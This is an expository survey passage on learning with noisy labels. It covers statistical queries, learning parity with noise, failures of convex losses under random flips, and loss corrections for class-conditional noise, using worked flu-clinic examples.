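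Suppose the flu clinic wants the probability that a patient has flu without fever, which is 0.08 in the clean distribution. Region A consists of the patients without fever, so p = 0.70, and r = 0 because patients with fever never have the property. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the fraction of patients in region A with a flu label is about 0.2686. The formula gives 0.70 × (0.2686 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.08, which matches the clean probability.

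Unlike ERM, this calculation uses the flip rate, so it is sensitive to errors in that rate. A clinic that believed the rate was 0.25 would get 0.026, about a third of the true value. Kearns therefore runs the learning algorithm many times, once for each value on a fine grid of flip rates between 0 and one half. One of these guesses must be nearly right, and its run produces a good rule. To find that rule, the learner tests all the rules on fresh noisy examples and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. This works because random flips preserve the ranking of rules by error. The selection step is ERM over a short list of candidates, so it is easy to compute.

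Dividing by 1−2ρ magnifies any error in q̃, so the main term in the sample size grows by a factor of 1/(1−2ρ_b)². Rewriting an algorithm as a series of queries can increase the sample size further. For conjunctions that involve k of n attributes, an algorithm by Haussler needs a clean sample whose size grows linearly with k and only logarithmically with n. The sample size for Kearns's noise-tolerant version also grows logarithmically with n, but it grows with k³ and 1/ε⁴.

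Kearns found that practically every class then known to be efficiently learnable was learnable from statistical queries, often after modest changes to the existing algorithm. These classes include decision lists, axis-aligned rectangles in any number of dimensions, and half-spaces through the origin when the distribution of inputs is symmetric around it. For example, the noise-free algorithm for rectangles draws the smallest box around the positive examples, so one distant negative example mislabeled as positive would stretch the box. The statistical version cuts each axis into short intervals, estimates the share of positives in each interval, and places the boundary where that share first becomes significant.

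Kearns also relaxed the assumption of a constant flip rate. He let an adversary choose a separate rate for each successive example before the learner draws any of them, as long as the average stays below a limit under one half. The errors may then arrive in bursts, as when a machine malfunctions for an afternoon. Any class that is efficiently learnable at a constant rate is also efficiently learnable under these varying rates, essentially because the learner can shuffle the sample first. The theory still requires the errors to be independent of the attributes. Flip rates that vary with x are a different and harder problem, even if all of them are below one half.

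### Parity functions

Parity functions are an important class that does not fit the model. A parity function takes n binary attributes and returns 1 when an odd number of the attributes in a hidden subset equal 1. Without noise it is easy to learn, because each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination finds the hidden subset once there are n independent equations.

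Statistical queries reveal almost nothing about which parity function is the target. Kearns calculated how much the correct answer to a query varies when the parity is chosen at random and the inputs are uniformly random. For every query, the variance is at most 1/2^(n+2), where n is the number of attributes. With 100 attributes, the standard deviation is below 10⁻¹⁵. The learner could therefore be given each query's average answer over all parities, and that answer would almost always be within tolerance. After polynomially many queries, nearly all parities remain possible. Any two of them disagree on half of the inputs, so no single hypothesis is close to more than one. The proof needs no unproven assumption about computational complexity.

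There are only 2^n parities, so by the earlier bounds a sample of order n/(1−2ρ)² is enough for ERM at a fixed ε and δ. But ERM has to find the parity that best fits the sample, which takes on the order of 2^n steps if the learner tries every parity. Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise, and cryptographers have built encryption and authentication schemes on the assumption that it is hard.

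Gaussian elimination fails because it adds equations together, and the errors accumulate. The sum of t noisy labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1−2ρ)^t. With 64 attributes, isolating one by elimination typically requires adding about 32 equations. At a flip rate ρ = 0.2, the probability that the result is correct exceeds ½ by only about 4 in 100 million, and a majority vote would need over a hundred trillion independent results of that quality to be informative.

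An algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, published in journal form in 2003, uses far fewer equations per sum. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) explain it clearly in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*. For 64 attributes, the algorithm divides them into three blocks of about 21. It sorts a very large sample into buckets, so that all examples in a bucket have the same last block, and adds one example in each bucket to each of the others, which cancels the last block to zeros. It does the same with the middle block, then looks for a sum of the resulting examples that isolates a single attribute. Each such sum combines at most 8 original examples, so it is correct about 50.8 percent of the time, and a majority vote over many thousands of separate sums determines whether that attribute is in the hidden subset.

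In general the sums combine at most √n examples, and both the running time and the sample size are 2^O(n/log n). This running time is better than 2^n but still far from polynomial, and it relies on far more data than the problem statistically requires. In 2005 Lyubashevsky reduced the sample size to n^(1+γ), for any small constant γ, by combining the original examples into synthetic ones, but this raised the running time to 2^O(n/log log n). Kothari and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that both results were still the state of the art.

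Learnability from statistical queries, Kearns's model, is sufficient for tolerating random label noise, but the algorithm also showed that it is not necessary. If the hidden subset lies within the first log n · log log n attributes, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, while the number of statistical queries needed is still superpolynomial.

Progress since 2024 has mostly concerned special cases. When flips are rare, the learner can draw n examples and solve as if all of them were clean. With 100 attributes, all 100 examples are clean in about one attempt in three at a flip rate of 0.01, but in only about one in five billion at a rate of 0.2. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) gives 2^O(ρn) as the best running time of this type, where ρ is the flip rate. This is polynomial only when ρ is of order (log n)/n or smaller.

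Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024), in *Learning Sparse Parity with Noise in Linear Samples*, study parities that involve at most k of n attributes. Trying every subset takes time O(n/k)^k. They instead combine Gaussian elimination with random guesses about which attributes are irrelevant. If a guess keeps all k relevant attributes, elimination solves a much smaller system and needs fewer clean labels. The running time falls to O(ρn/k)^k when n is larger than k/ρ, so the speedup is greatest when the flip rate ρ is small. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)* (2025) presents this as part of a broader framework that runs in polynomial space and avoids fast matrix multiplication.

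*Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) proves that an algorithm that succeeds only occasionally on a longer, noisier version of the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem can be converted into one that succeeds almost always on the original. So if the original is hard to solve reliably, the longer, noisier version is hard to solve even occasionally.

Kothari and colleagues study the reverse task, refutation. Their algorithm receives labels that are coin tosses and produces a certificate that no parity matches noticeably more than half of them. It runs about as fast as the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman and works for any set of attribute values. They also show that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of optimization methods, cannot match it on a closely related distribution of problems. For parities with few attributes per equation, the hierarchy captures all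 the best known algorithms, so researchers use its limits as evidence of hardness. For ordinary noisy parities, those limits would suggest a running time exponential in n, but the bucketing method is already faster than that, so any evidence that 2^O(n/log n) is optimal must come from another source.

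## Convex losses under random label flips

Random flips preserve the ranking of rules under the 0–1 loss, but finding the best rule under that loss is often intractable. The 0–1 loss is flat except for a jump, so a small change in a classifier's parameters usually leaves the error unchanged and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Practical systems therefore compute a real-valued score s(x), predict its sign, and minimize a convex function of the margin v = y·s(x), with labels now written as +1 and −1. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct. Logistic regression uses the loss ln(1 + e^−v), and support vector machines use the hinge loss max(0, 1−v). AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm that builds a weighted vote of simple classifiers by adjusting one weight at a time, uses e^−v. If the score is linear in the weights, the average of such a loss is convex in the weights, so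 every local minimum is global and standard methods find one quickly.

Flipping a label turns the margin v into −v. The expected loss φ on a noisy example is therefore

(1−ρ)φ(v) + ρφ(−v) = (1−2ρ)φ(v) + ρ[φ(v) + φ(−v)].

The first term on the right is the clean loss, scaled down. With the 0–1 loss, the bracket equals 1 for every nonzero v, so noise doesn't change how classifiers rank. With the logistic loss, the bracket is 1.39 at v = 0 and 5.01 at v = ±5. Noise therefore penalizes large scores, whether they are right or wrong, and this penalty can change which classifier ranks best.

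### Four points in the plane

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) shows how bad the change can be. Its data set has one copy of (1, 0), one of (γ, 5γ) and two of (γ, −γ), all with positive labels, where γ is a small positive number. A linear classifier scores each point as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights (1, 0) classify every point correctly, and scaling up these weights drives the loss to zero when the labels are clean.

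Now let γ = 0.05, flip 10 percent of the labels, and minimize the expected logistic loss. The minimizer is about (2.92, 3.54):

| Point | Copies | Score | Fitted chance of a positive label | Actual chance in noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), "large margin" | 1 | 2.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| (0.05, 0.25), "puller" | 1 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| (0.05, −0.05), "penalizer" | 2 | −0.03 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

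The classifier misclassifies both penalizers, and therefore half of the clean data. More examples would not help, because the classifier already minimizes the exact noisy risk.

The large-margin point has a score of w₁, and its flipped copies incur a large loss when w₁ is large. With w₁ held near 3 and w₂ at zero, the other three points score only about 0.15 and incur nearly the same loss as they would at a score of zero. Raising w₂ increases the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's, and there are only two penalizers, so the total loss falls. It keeps falling until the penalizers' scores are below zero.

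For the general proof, Long and Servedio choose γ so that the minimizer is (α, (1+γ)α) for some positive α. Each penalizer then has a negative score, −γ²α. The loss must be what they call a convex potential, meaning that it is convex, nonincreasing and continuously differentiable, has a negative slope at zero, and tends to zero for large margins. The logistic and exponential losses qualify, but the hinge loss does not because it has a kink.

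In the theorem, the loss and the flip rate are fixed first, and γ, always below 1/6, depends on both. People often summarize the result as "any amount of noise defeats any convex loss", which omits this order. For the logistic loss, the penalizers are misclassified when γ is below about 0.057 at a 10 percent flip rate, but only when it is below about 0.0085 at a 1 percent rate. With γ = 0.05 and 1 percent flips, the minimizer classifies all four points correctly. Long and Servedio explicitly leave open whether convex boosters can tolerate noise at rates that depend on γ.

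Stopping the optimization early does not solve the problem, because the points can be rotated so that the minimizer lies on a coordinate axis, and a booster then reaches it in its first round.

They also ran three boosters on 100 artificial data sets with 21 binary features and 10 percent of the labels flipped. A majority vote of the features classifies every clean example correctly. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33 percent for AdaBoost, 30 percent for LogitBoost (which uses the logistic loss) and 27 percent for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly on mistakes. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) finds the same mechanism in LogitBoost on a problem of this kind, with large weights on mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers and a small weight on each penalizer.

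### Losses with a constant sum

The extra penalty disappears if φ(v) + φ(−v) equals some constant C for every v. The noisy risk is then

(1−2ρ) × clean risk + ρC,

so the two risks have the same minimizers in any class of classifiers, and the learner does not need to know ρ. The 0–1 loss has C = 1, which gives back the formula for disagreement rates.

In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (2011), Manwani and Sastry found that, of the losses they studied, only the 0–1 loss and the squared error tolerate random flips. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry stated the constant-sum condition, now called symmetry, in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014). The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^v) is smooth and meets this condition with C = 1, but it is not convex.

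A symmetric loss can be convex only if it is a straight line. Symmetry means φ(v) = C − φ(−v). If φ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so φ is both convex and concave. A straight line that falls as the margin grows has no lower bound, so no useful convex loss is both symmetric and bounded below.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, gave up the lower bound. Their "unhinged" loss is 1 − v, the hinge loss without its flat part. It escapes the 2010 theorem because it does not level off at zero for large margins.

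For a linear score, the expected unhinged loss is 1 − w·E[yx]. It can fall without limit as the weights grow, so the learner has to cap their length. The best weights then point in the direction of E[yx], the average of the attribute vectors with the negative examples negated. Random flips multiply this average by 1−2ρ without changing its direction. For the four points, the direction is (1+3γ, 3γ), which gives each penalizer a score of γ × (1 + 3γ − 3γ) = γ. This is positive, so minimizing the unhinged loss classifies all four points correctly at every flip rate below one half.

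On the iris data with 40 percent of labels flipped, van Rooyen and colleagues measured an average error of 13 percent for the unhinged loss and 35 percent for the hinge loss. But on another of their data sets, with clean labels, the error was 19 percent for the unhinged loss and 5 percent for the hinge loss.

### Robust but inaccurate

Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, replied with a second small data set. It puts a quarter of the probability on (1, 0), a quarter on (γ, √(1−γ²)) and half on (γ, −2γ), and all labels are again positive. The weights (1, 0) still separate the data. But for γ below 0.0901, the average vector points so far upward that (γ, −2γ) gets a negative score. Minimizing the unhinged loss therefore gives a classifier that is wrong half of the time, with or without noise.

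This does not contradict the robustness theorem, which guarantees only that noise makes the classifier no worse. The weakness arises because the loss is linear, so increasing the margin on a correctly classified point lowers the loss as much as an equal increase on a misclassified one. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss has done reasonably well on natural data. They relate it to naive Bayes, a simple method that works best when each class forms a round cloud.

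Squared error has a similar weakness. Its best linear weights are E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[yx], and random flips again only shrink them by a factor of 1−2ρ. But on the four-point dataset from the 2010 paper, these weights misclassify both penalizers whenever γ is below 1/12, even if every label is clean.

Strong regularization has the same effect because it keeps the weights small, and any smooth convex potential is almost linear near zero. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty on the squared length of the weights brings the potential's minimizer as close as desired to the unhinged direction. The learner gains robustness to label flips but also makes the errors it would make with the unhinged loss.

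The part of the 2010 theorem about a fixed limit on the sum of the absolute weights seems to be of this type too. There, Long and Servedio make γ so small that the loss is practically linear over the permitted range, and the booster misclassifies nearly half of the data. The same calculation works without label flips, so it is weak evidence about noise.

### The model class

In the noisy data, each of the four points has a 90 percent chance of a positive label, but the linear model cannot give them all the same score. The logistic loss is proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. If the model could output 0.9 for all four points, minimizing the logistic loss would lead it to do so, and it would classify them all correctly.

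Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, build their case on this paradox. They first show that linear classifiers still fail when the loss treats the two classes differently, and that the minimizer can then do even worse than a coin toss. They then construct a boosting algorithm, ModaBoost, that uses the same convex losses and the same procedure but can build several kinds of model. It fails on the Long–Servedio data with linear classifiers, but with decision trees or nearest neighbours it finds the best classifier at any flip rate below one half, if the loss treats the classes alike. The tree can consist of only its root, which predicts 0.9 for every example.

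Van Rooyen and colleagues note that a linear classifier with a bias term, a constant added to every score, also solves the problem trivially. Adding each point's mirror image through the origin, with a negative label, removes this trivial solution. A bias of zero is then optimal by symmetry and convexity, and the logistic loss fails as before. A tree now needs one split, on the sign of x₁, so the contrast between the two models remains.

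The failure under random flips requires both a convex potential and a model too limited to represent the noisy probabilities. The 2023 version of the paper, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, concludes that neither losses nor algorithms cause it, which is too strong because the unhinged loss solves the original problem with the same linear class. The 2010 paper had already said that a booster that can choose any function could give all of its mistakes the same low loss. In 2015 van Rooyen and colleagues proved the general version: if the class contains every function, any loss whose minimizer gives the best classifier on clean data also does so under random flips.

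A richer model generally needs more examples. Mansour and colleagues assume that the learner trains on the whole domain, so their results do not address this requirement. Their upper bound on the number of boosting rounds for a tree is also exponential in the corresponding bound for a linear classifier.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory extends the 2015 straight-line result to more than two classes. With K classes, a loss is symmetric if its values over all K possible labels always add up to the same constant. Minimizing a symmetric loss tolerates flips that are uniform over the wrong labels, as long as the flip rate is below 1 − 1/K. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) proves that every loss splits, uniquely up to constants, into a symmetric part and a part that ignores the label. For cross-entropy,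 the multi-class logistic loss, the symmetric part is the average score of all classes minus the score of the labelled class. The paper also shows that, up to constants and rescaling, this multi-class unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and never rises with the labelled class's score.

Most work on neural networks gives up convexity instead, since the training problem is not convex anyway. The mean absolute error, 1 minus the predicted probability of the given label, is a popular symmetric loss. It resists noise but often trains slowly and underfits. Lemire Paquin and colleagues propose two losses that move gradually from the unhinged loss to the mean absolute error.

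Other researchers relax the symmetry condition. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) defines a "variation ratio" for each loss and proves that a smaller ratio brings the loss closer to symmetry and tightens a bound on its excess risk under noise. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) builds on asymmetric losses, a family that includes the symmetric losses and tolerates noise when clean labels dominate.

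*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies the symmetry condition to reward models, which learn from human choices between two answers. The loss depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. The guarantee also holds when recorded choices are flipped at different rates in the two directions.

*Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds to an existing loss a term that gives less weight to examples whose labels are implausible under the current model. Accuracy rose by up to 3.39 percent in the paper's experiments. The paper's learning bound allows arbitrary label noise but includes a term for the shift between the noisy and clean distributions. As in the general shift bounds, more data does not remove that term.

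Another approach is to keep the convex loss and improve the labels. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) shows that taking a majority vote over several labels per example can make even an inconsistent surrogate loss consistent. With three independent labels per example and a 10 percent flip rate, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. At a 2.8 percent error rate and γ = 0.05, the logistic minimizer classifies all four points correctly.

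Reweighting the examples can help against noise that is harder to handle than random label flips. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) cites a 2025 result for two classes in which a reweighted hinge loss, combined with soft outlier removal, tolerates a constant rate of malicious noise. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) has the booster minimize a worst-case probability of error instead of a potential function.

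## Flip rates that depend on the class, with the rates known

Many recording processes make one kind of error more often than the other. A clinic that records flu only after a positive swab misses some cases, but it seldom records flu in a patient who has something else. The class-conditional noise model describes this with two flip rates, ρ₊ for patients who have flu and ρ₋ for patients who don't. Each rate is the same for every patient in its class. This section assumes the learner knows both rates.

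The two flip rates must add up to less than one. If the sum is exactly one, true positives and true negatives are equally likely to get a positive label, so the labels carry no information about the true class. If it is above one, swapping all the recorded labels brings it below one. Either rate alone can exceed one half. For example, a register that misses 60 percent of true positives but contains no false positives is still usable.

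### A shifted threshold

When both rates are constant, the earlier formula for the chance of a positive noisy label simplifies to

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) η(x) + ρ₋.

This is an increasing function of η, so the noise leaves patients in the same order, from least to most likely to have flu. But it moves the point where the best prediction changes. Setting η to one half gives

η̃ = (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2,

and predicting flu wherever η̃ is above this threshold reproduces the Bayes classifier of the clean distribution. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derive the threshold as a special case of a formula for a wider family of corruptions.

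Take ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1. Then η̃ = 0.6η + 0.1, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, and the threshold is 0.4. A learner that follows the majority of noisy labels uses one half instead, which corresponds to η = 0.667. It therefore predicts "negative" wherever η lies between 0.5 and 0.667, and is wrong to do so. The flu clinic has one such group:

| Fever | Cough | η(x) | η̃(x) | Majority of noisy labels | Threshold 0.4 |
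|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.64 | flu | flu |
| yes | no | 0.60 | 0.46 | no flu | flu |
| no | yes | 0.20 | 0.22 | no flu | no flu |
| no | no | 0.05 | 0.13 | no flu | no flu |

The best rule, which predicts flu if there is fever, disagrees with 24.4 percent of the noisy labels. The rule that requires both symptoms disagrees with 23.6 percent, although its clean risk is higher (0.16 against 0.14). Unequal flip rates can therefore reverse the ranking of two rules, whereas equal rates below one half never do. More data makes ERM more likely to choose the worse rule.

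The damage in this example depends on inherent noise. If a fixed rule determined every true label, η̃ would be 0.7 for positives and 0.1 for negatives, and the majority noisy label would be correct at every point.

The threshold depends only on the difference between the two rates. A clinic that believes the rates are 0.35 and 0.15 still gets a threshold of 0.4. If it underestimates ρ₊ alone by 0.1, it uses a threshold of 0.45 and misclassifies patients with η between 0.5 and 0.583.

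If missing a case of flu is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule on clean data predicts flu whenever η exceeds 0.1. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) shows that a threshold of δ on clean data becomes ρ₋ + (1−ρ₊−ρ₋)δ on noisy data, which is 0.16 here. Patients with only a cough are above this threshold, so the rule predicts flu for them.

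The most direct way to use the formula is to estimate η̃ as if the labels were clean, for example by logistic regression, and then apply the shifted threshold. Menon and colleagues prove that the resulting excess risk on clean data is at most a constant times the square root of the estimator's excess loss on noisy data. This excess loss goes to zero only if the model can represent η̃, which the noise can make harder. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds are linear in the attributes. Even when this holds for η, it generally fails for η̃, which flattens out at 0.1 and 0.7.

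### The corrected loss

The flip rates can also go into the loss function. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), looked for a corrected loss ℓ̃ whose average over the random flips equals the original loss ℓ on the true label. With labels written as +1 and −1 and a score s, this gives one equation for each true label:

(1−ρ₊) ℓ̃(s, +1) + ρ₊ ℓ̃(s, −1) = ℓ(s, +1)

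ρ₋ ℓ̃(s, +1) + (1−ρ₋) ℓ̃(s, −1) = ℓ(s, −1)

The coefficients on the left form the noise matrix, and inverting it solves for the corrected loss:

ℓ̃(s, +1) = [(1−ρ₋) ℓ(s, +1) − ρ₊ ℓ(s, −1)] / (1−ρ₊−ρ₋)

ℓ̃(s, −1) = [(1−ρ₊) ℓ(s, −1) − ρ₋ ℓ(s, +1)] / (1−ρ₊−ρ₋)

With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, an observed positive has the corrected loss 1.5ℓ(s, +1) − 0.5ℓ(s, −1). For the 0–1 loss, the values are:

| Observed label | Classifier predicts positive | Classifier predicts negative |
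|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Negative | 1.167 | −0.167 |

Averaged over the label noise, the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. A true positive keeps its label 70 percent of the time, so the average loss is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1.167 = 0 for predicting "positive" and 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.167) = 1 for predicting "negative". A true negative keeps its label 90 percent of the time, so the average loss is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.167) = 0 for predicting "negative" and 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 1.167 = 1 for predicting "positive".

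Since the equality holds for each true label separately, the expected corrected loss on noisy data equals the clean risk for every classifier, whatever the distribution of the attributes. ERM with the corrected loss is therefore consistent within any class of classifiers for which ERM works on clean data. As the sample grows, its clean risk under ℓ approaches the lowest in that class, even if the class contains no good approximation to η.

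Van Rooyen and Williamson point out that the idea is implicit in Kearns's work on statistical queries. They extend it to any corruption whose matrix has a left inverse. Such corruptions include partial labels, where each record lists several candidate labels and the true one is always among them.

### Weighting the two classes

For the 0–1 loss, the correction is equivalent to weighting the classes differently. On an observed positive, the corrected loss is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 higher for an error than for a correct answer. On an observed negative, the difference is 1.167 − (−0.167) = 1.333. The ratio is 3 to 2, so the learner can count disagreements, weighting observed positives by 0.6 and observed negatives by 0.4. The weight for negatives is the noisy threshold, and the weight for positives is one minus that threshold.

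The two methods differ once a convex surrogate replaces the 0–1 loss. The first substitutes the surrogate and then corrects it, which gives the corrected loss above. The second weights the errors and then replaces each with the surrogate, which gives a weighted logistic regression or a support vector machine with different penalties for the two classes. Practitioners were already using both when Natarajan and colleagues proved that the correct weights make them consistent under class-conditional noise.

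That guarantee compares the learner with the best of all possible classifiers, so it requires a class of scores that grows rich enough to approximate the best score. In a restricted class, weighting can fail. If the two flip rates are equal, the weights are equal too, and the method is ordinary logistic regression, which misclassifies half of the clean data in Long and Servedio's four-point example. The corrected logistic loss avoids this problem because its expected value on the noisy points is the clean logistic risk, and a linear score that separates the points can drive that risk to zero.

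### Importance weights

Importance weighting treats the noise explicitly as distribution shift. It multiplies the loss on each noisy example by P(x, y)/P̃(x, y), the ratio of the clean to the noisy probability of that example. The attributes have the same distribution in both, so the ratio is η/η̃ for an observed positive and (1−η)/(1−η̃) for an observed negative. *Analyze the Robustness of Classifiers under Label Noise* (2023) writes it in terms of the noisy probabilities and the flip rates alone. For an observed positive it is

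(η̃(x) − ρ₋) / [(1−ρ₊−ρ₋) η̃(x)],

and for an observed negative, 1−η̃(x) replaces η̃(x) and ρ₊ replaces ρ₋ in the numerator.

Of 100 patients with fever and no cough, 46 on average have a positive label, and each of these gets a weight of 0.6/0.46 = 1.304. The other 54 each get a weight of 0.4/0.54 = 0.741. The weighted totals are 60 positive and 40 negative, as in the clean distribution.

Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, prove that importance reweighting makes any surrogate loss for ordinary classification usable with noisy labels. The true weights are never negative, so a convex loss stays convex. The true weights also solve the four-point example, because every flipped label there gets a weight of zero.

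The drawback is that the learner has to estimate η̃ for every x before training the classifier, and a learner with a good estimate of η̃ could just apply the shifted threshold. Reweighting seems most useful when the final classifier has to be simple, such as a linear rule, and a more flexible model can supply the weights. An estimate of η̃ below 0.1 or above 0.7 gives a negative weight, so in practice the learner must also truncate the estimates.

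### The forward correction

The corrected loss uses the inverse of the noise matrix to adjust the loss for each label. Patrini and collaborators named this the backward correction. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), they also proposed a forward correction for neural networks, which passes the model's predictions through the noise matrix and compares the result with the noisy labels, so it needs no inverse.

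Suppose a network gives a patient a 0.6 chance of flu. The forward correction turns this into 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.46 and computes the logarithmic loss, which is −ln 0.46 if the observed label is positive and −ln 0.54 if it is negative. The expected loss is lowest when the transformed prediction equals η̃, which happens when the original prediction equals η. After training, the learner removes the correction and applies the usual threshold of one half to the network's output.

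This argument requires a loss whose expected value is lowest at the true probabilities, such as the logarithmic loss, and a model that can represent η. If the model cannot represent η, the forward correction finds the best fit to the noisy probabilities, which may differ from the classifier that the backward correction would find. Even when both conditions hold, the forward-corrected loss has the same minimizer as the clean risk but does not estimate its value.

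The forward correction often did better in the 2016 experiments. The paper attributes this to optimization. The backward correction adds up the losses for every possible label, with coefficients that can differ by orders of magnitude, while the forward correction always compares ordinary probabilities. With either correction, accuracy was consistently within a few percentage points of that from training on clean data. Without correction, noise could worsen performance by 40 percent or more. The main exception was CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, where errors in estimating the noise matrix removed most of the gain.

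Forward-corrected networks can still memorize noisy labels. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) proposes keeping the training loss above a lower limit, because noise limits how low the loss can go without memorization. Suppose a fixed rule determines the true labels, half of them are positive, and the flip rates are again 0.3 and 0.1. The perfect classifier then has an expected forward-corrected loss of about 0.47. A network that memorizes every observed label can reach about 0.21 on the training set, so a training loss well below 0.47 is a sign of overfitting.

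### Variance and negative losses

The corrected loss is right on average but varies more from example to example. The ordinary 0–1 loss lies between 0 and 1, while the corrected version lies between −0.5 and 1.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, doubling the range quadruples the number of examples needed for the same guarantee, so the flu clinic would need about 20,700 records instead of 5,170.

In general the range grows by the factor

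(1 + |ρ₊ − ρ₋|) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

and so does the bound on the slope of a corrected surrogate loss, which determines the error term in the guarantee of Natarajan and colleagues. Equal rates of 0.2 have the same sum as 0.3 and 0.1 but give a factor of 1.67 instead of 2, so by this measure lopsided noise costs more. Van Rooyen and Williamson show that the correction affects the constant and not the rate of learning. This is also true in the favourable case where the class contains a perfect rule and the excess risk falls like 1/m, where m is the number of examples. How close these constants are to the minimum that any method must pay is a question for the comparison of the cases.

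Scott and Zhang (2019), in *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions*, use the same factor to combine data sets with different flip rates. Their error bound is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to its number of records divided by the square of the factor. In one of their examples, ten sources have 100 records each. Nine have flip rates of 1 percent and the tenth has rates of 49 percent, so the tenth should get only about one part in 20,000 of the total weight. Equal weights would make the bound about 15 times as large.

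Negative losses cause a different problem for flexible models. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the corrected logistic loss for an observed positive is ln(1 + e^−s) − 0.5s, which falls without limit as the score s grows. The loss for the other label offsets this in expectation, but in a sample it does so only if the share of positive labels at x lies between 0.1 and 0.7, the range that the noise model allows for η̃. If a patient's attributes are unique, the observed share is 0 or 1. A model that can fit each patient separately can therefore push the average training loss towards minus infinity without learning anything. Limiting the size of the weights or the flexibility of the model prevents this.

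### Which losses stay convex

Subtracting one convex function from another can destroy convexity, as it does when the hinge loss is corrected. For an observed positive with score s, the corrected loss is 1.5·max(0, 1−s) − 0.5·max(0, 1+s). Its slope is −1.5 for scores below −1 and −2 between −1 and 1. A convex function's slope can never decrease, so the corrected loss is not convex.

Natarajan and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition: the loss has the same second derivative in s for both labels. The corrected loss then has the same second derivative as the original. The logistic loss, the squared error and the Huber loss (quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones) satisfy this condition.

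For the hinge loss, the expected corrected loss is still convex because it equals the clean risk. With enough data, its sample average is everywhere close to a convex function. The learner can therefore get a nearly optimal result by minimizing the largest convex function that lies below the sample average, but that function is generally hard to compute. When examples arrive one at a time, gradient descent with corrected gradients is easier. It needs only the expected loss to be convex, so the hinge loss works without modification.

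Van Rooyen and Williamson explain why some losses stay convex after the correction. They call a loss canonical if, for two classes, it has the form −ys + Ψ(s), where Ψ is convex and does not depend on the label. The correction changes only the first term, which is linear, so the sum stays convex. The logistic loss has this form after rescaling, and in the example above the correction added only the linear term −0.5s.

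Their theorem applies to any number of classes and to every corruption with a left inverse. It also refutes a claim, stated without proof by Cid-Sueiro and collaborators in 2014, that the correction preserves convexity only if the inverse matrix has no negative entries. They show that essentially every loss can be rewritten in canonical form, but doing so changes what the score means. A model that is linear in the new score is generally not linear in the old one, so the theorem does not make the corrected hinge loss convex for an ordinary linear classifier.

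### Experiments, old and new

Natarajan and colleagues tested the corrected logistic loss and class-weighted support vector machines on synthetic and benchmark data with artificially flipped labels. In 2013, they reported over 88 percent accuracy on a synthetic problem with overlapping classes and 40 percent of the labels corrupted. On the benchmarks, their methods were competitive with other noise-tolerant algorithms of the time. Their theory assumes known flip rates, but in the 2018 version's experiments they chose the class weight by cross-validation, so those results do not directly test the formula for the weight.

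A common way to learn the rates is to have experts check a small part of the data. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) uses such an audited sample, in which each example has both its true and its noisy label, to estimate the flip rates by counting. It estimates η̃ from a large noisy sample, then relabels the noisy examples with the shifted threshold, but only where the estimate of η̃ is more than a margin τ from the threshold, because errors in the estimates could put closer examples on the wrong side.

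For the examples inside the margin, either experts supply the true labels, or the learner converts η̃ back into an estimate of η and draws a random label with that probability, redrawing it in every pass through the data. The random draws preserve the uncertainty that a fixed label would hide.

One of their simulations uses exactly the rates 0.3 and 0.1, with 10 attributes, 500 audited examples and 5,000 noisy ones. The average excess risk over 500 trials was:

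| Training method | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| Audited examples only | 0.138 |
| Noisy examples, no correction | 0.075 |
| Threshold with random labels inside the margin | 0.043 |
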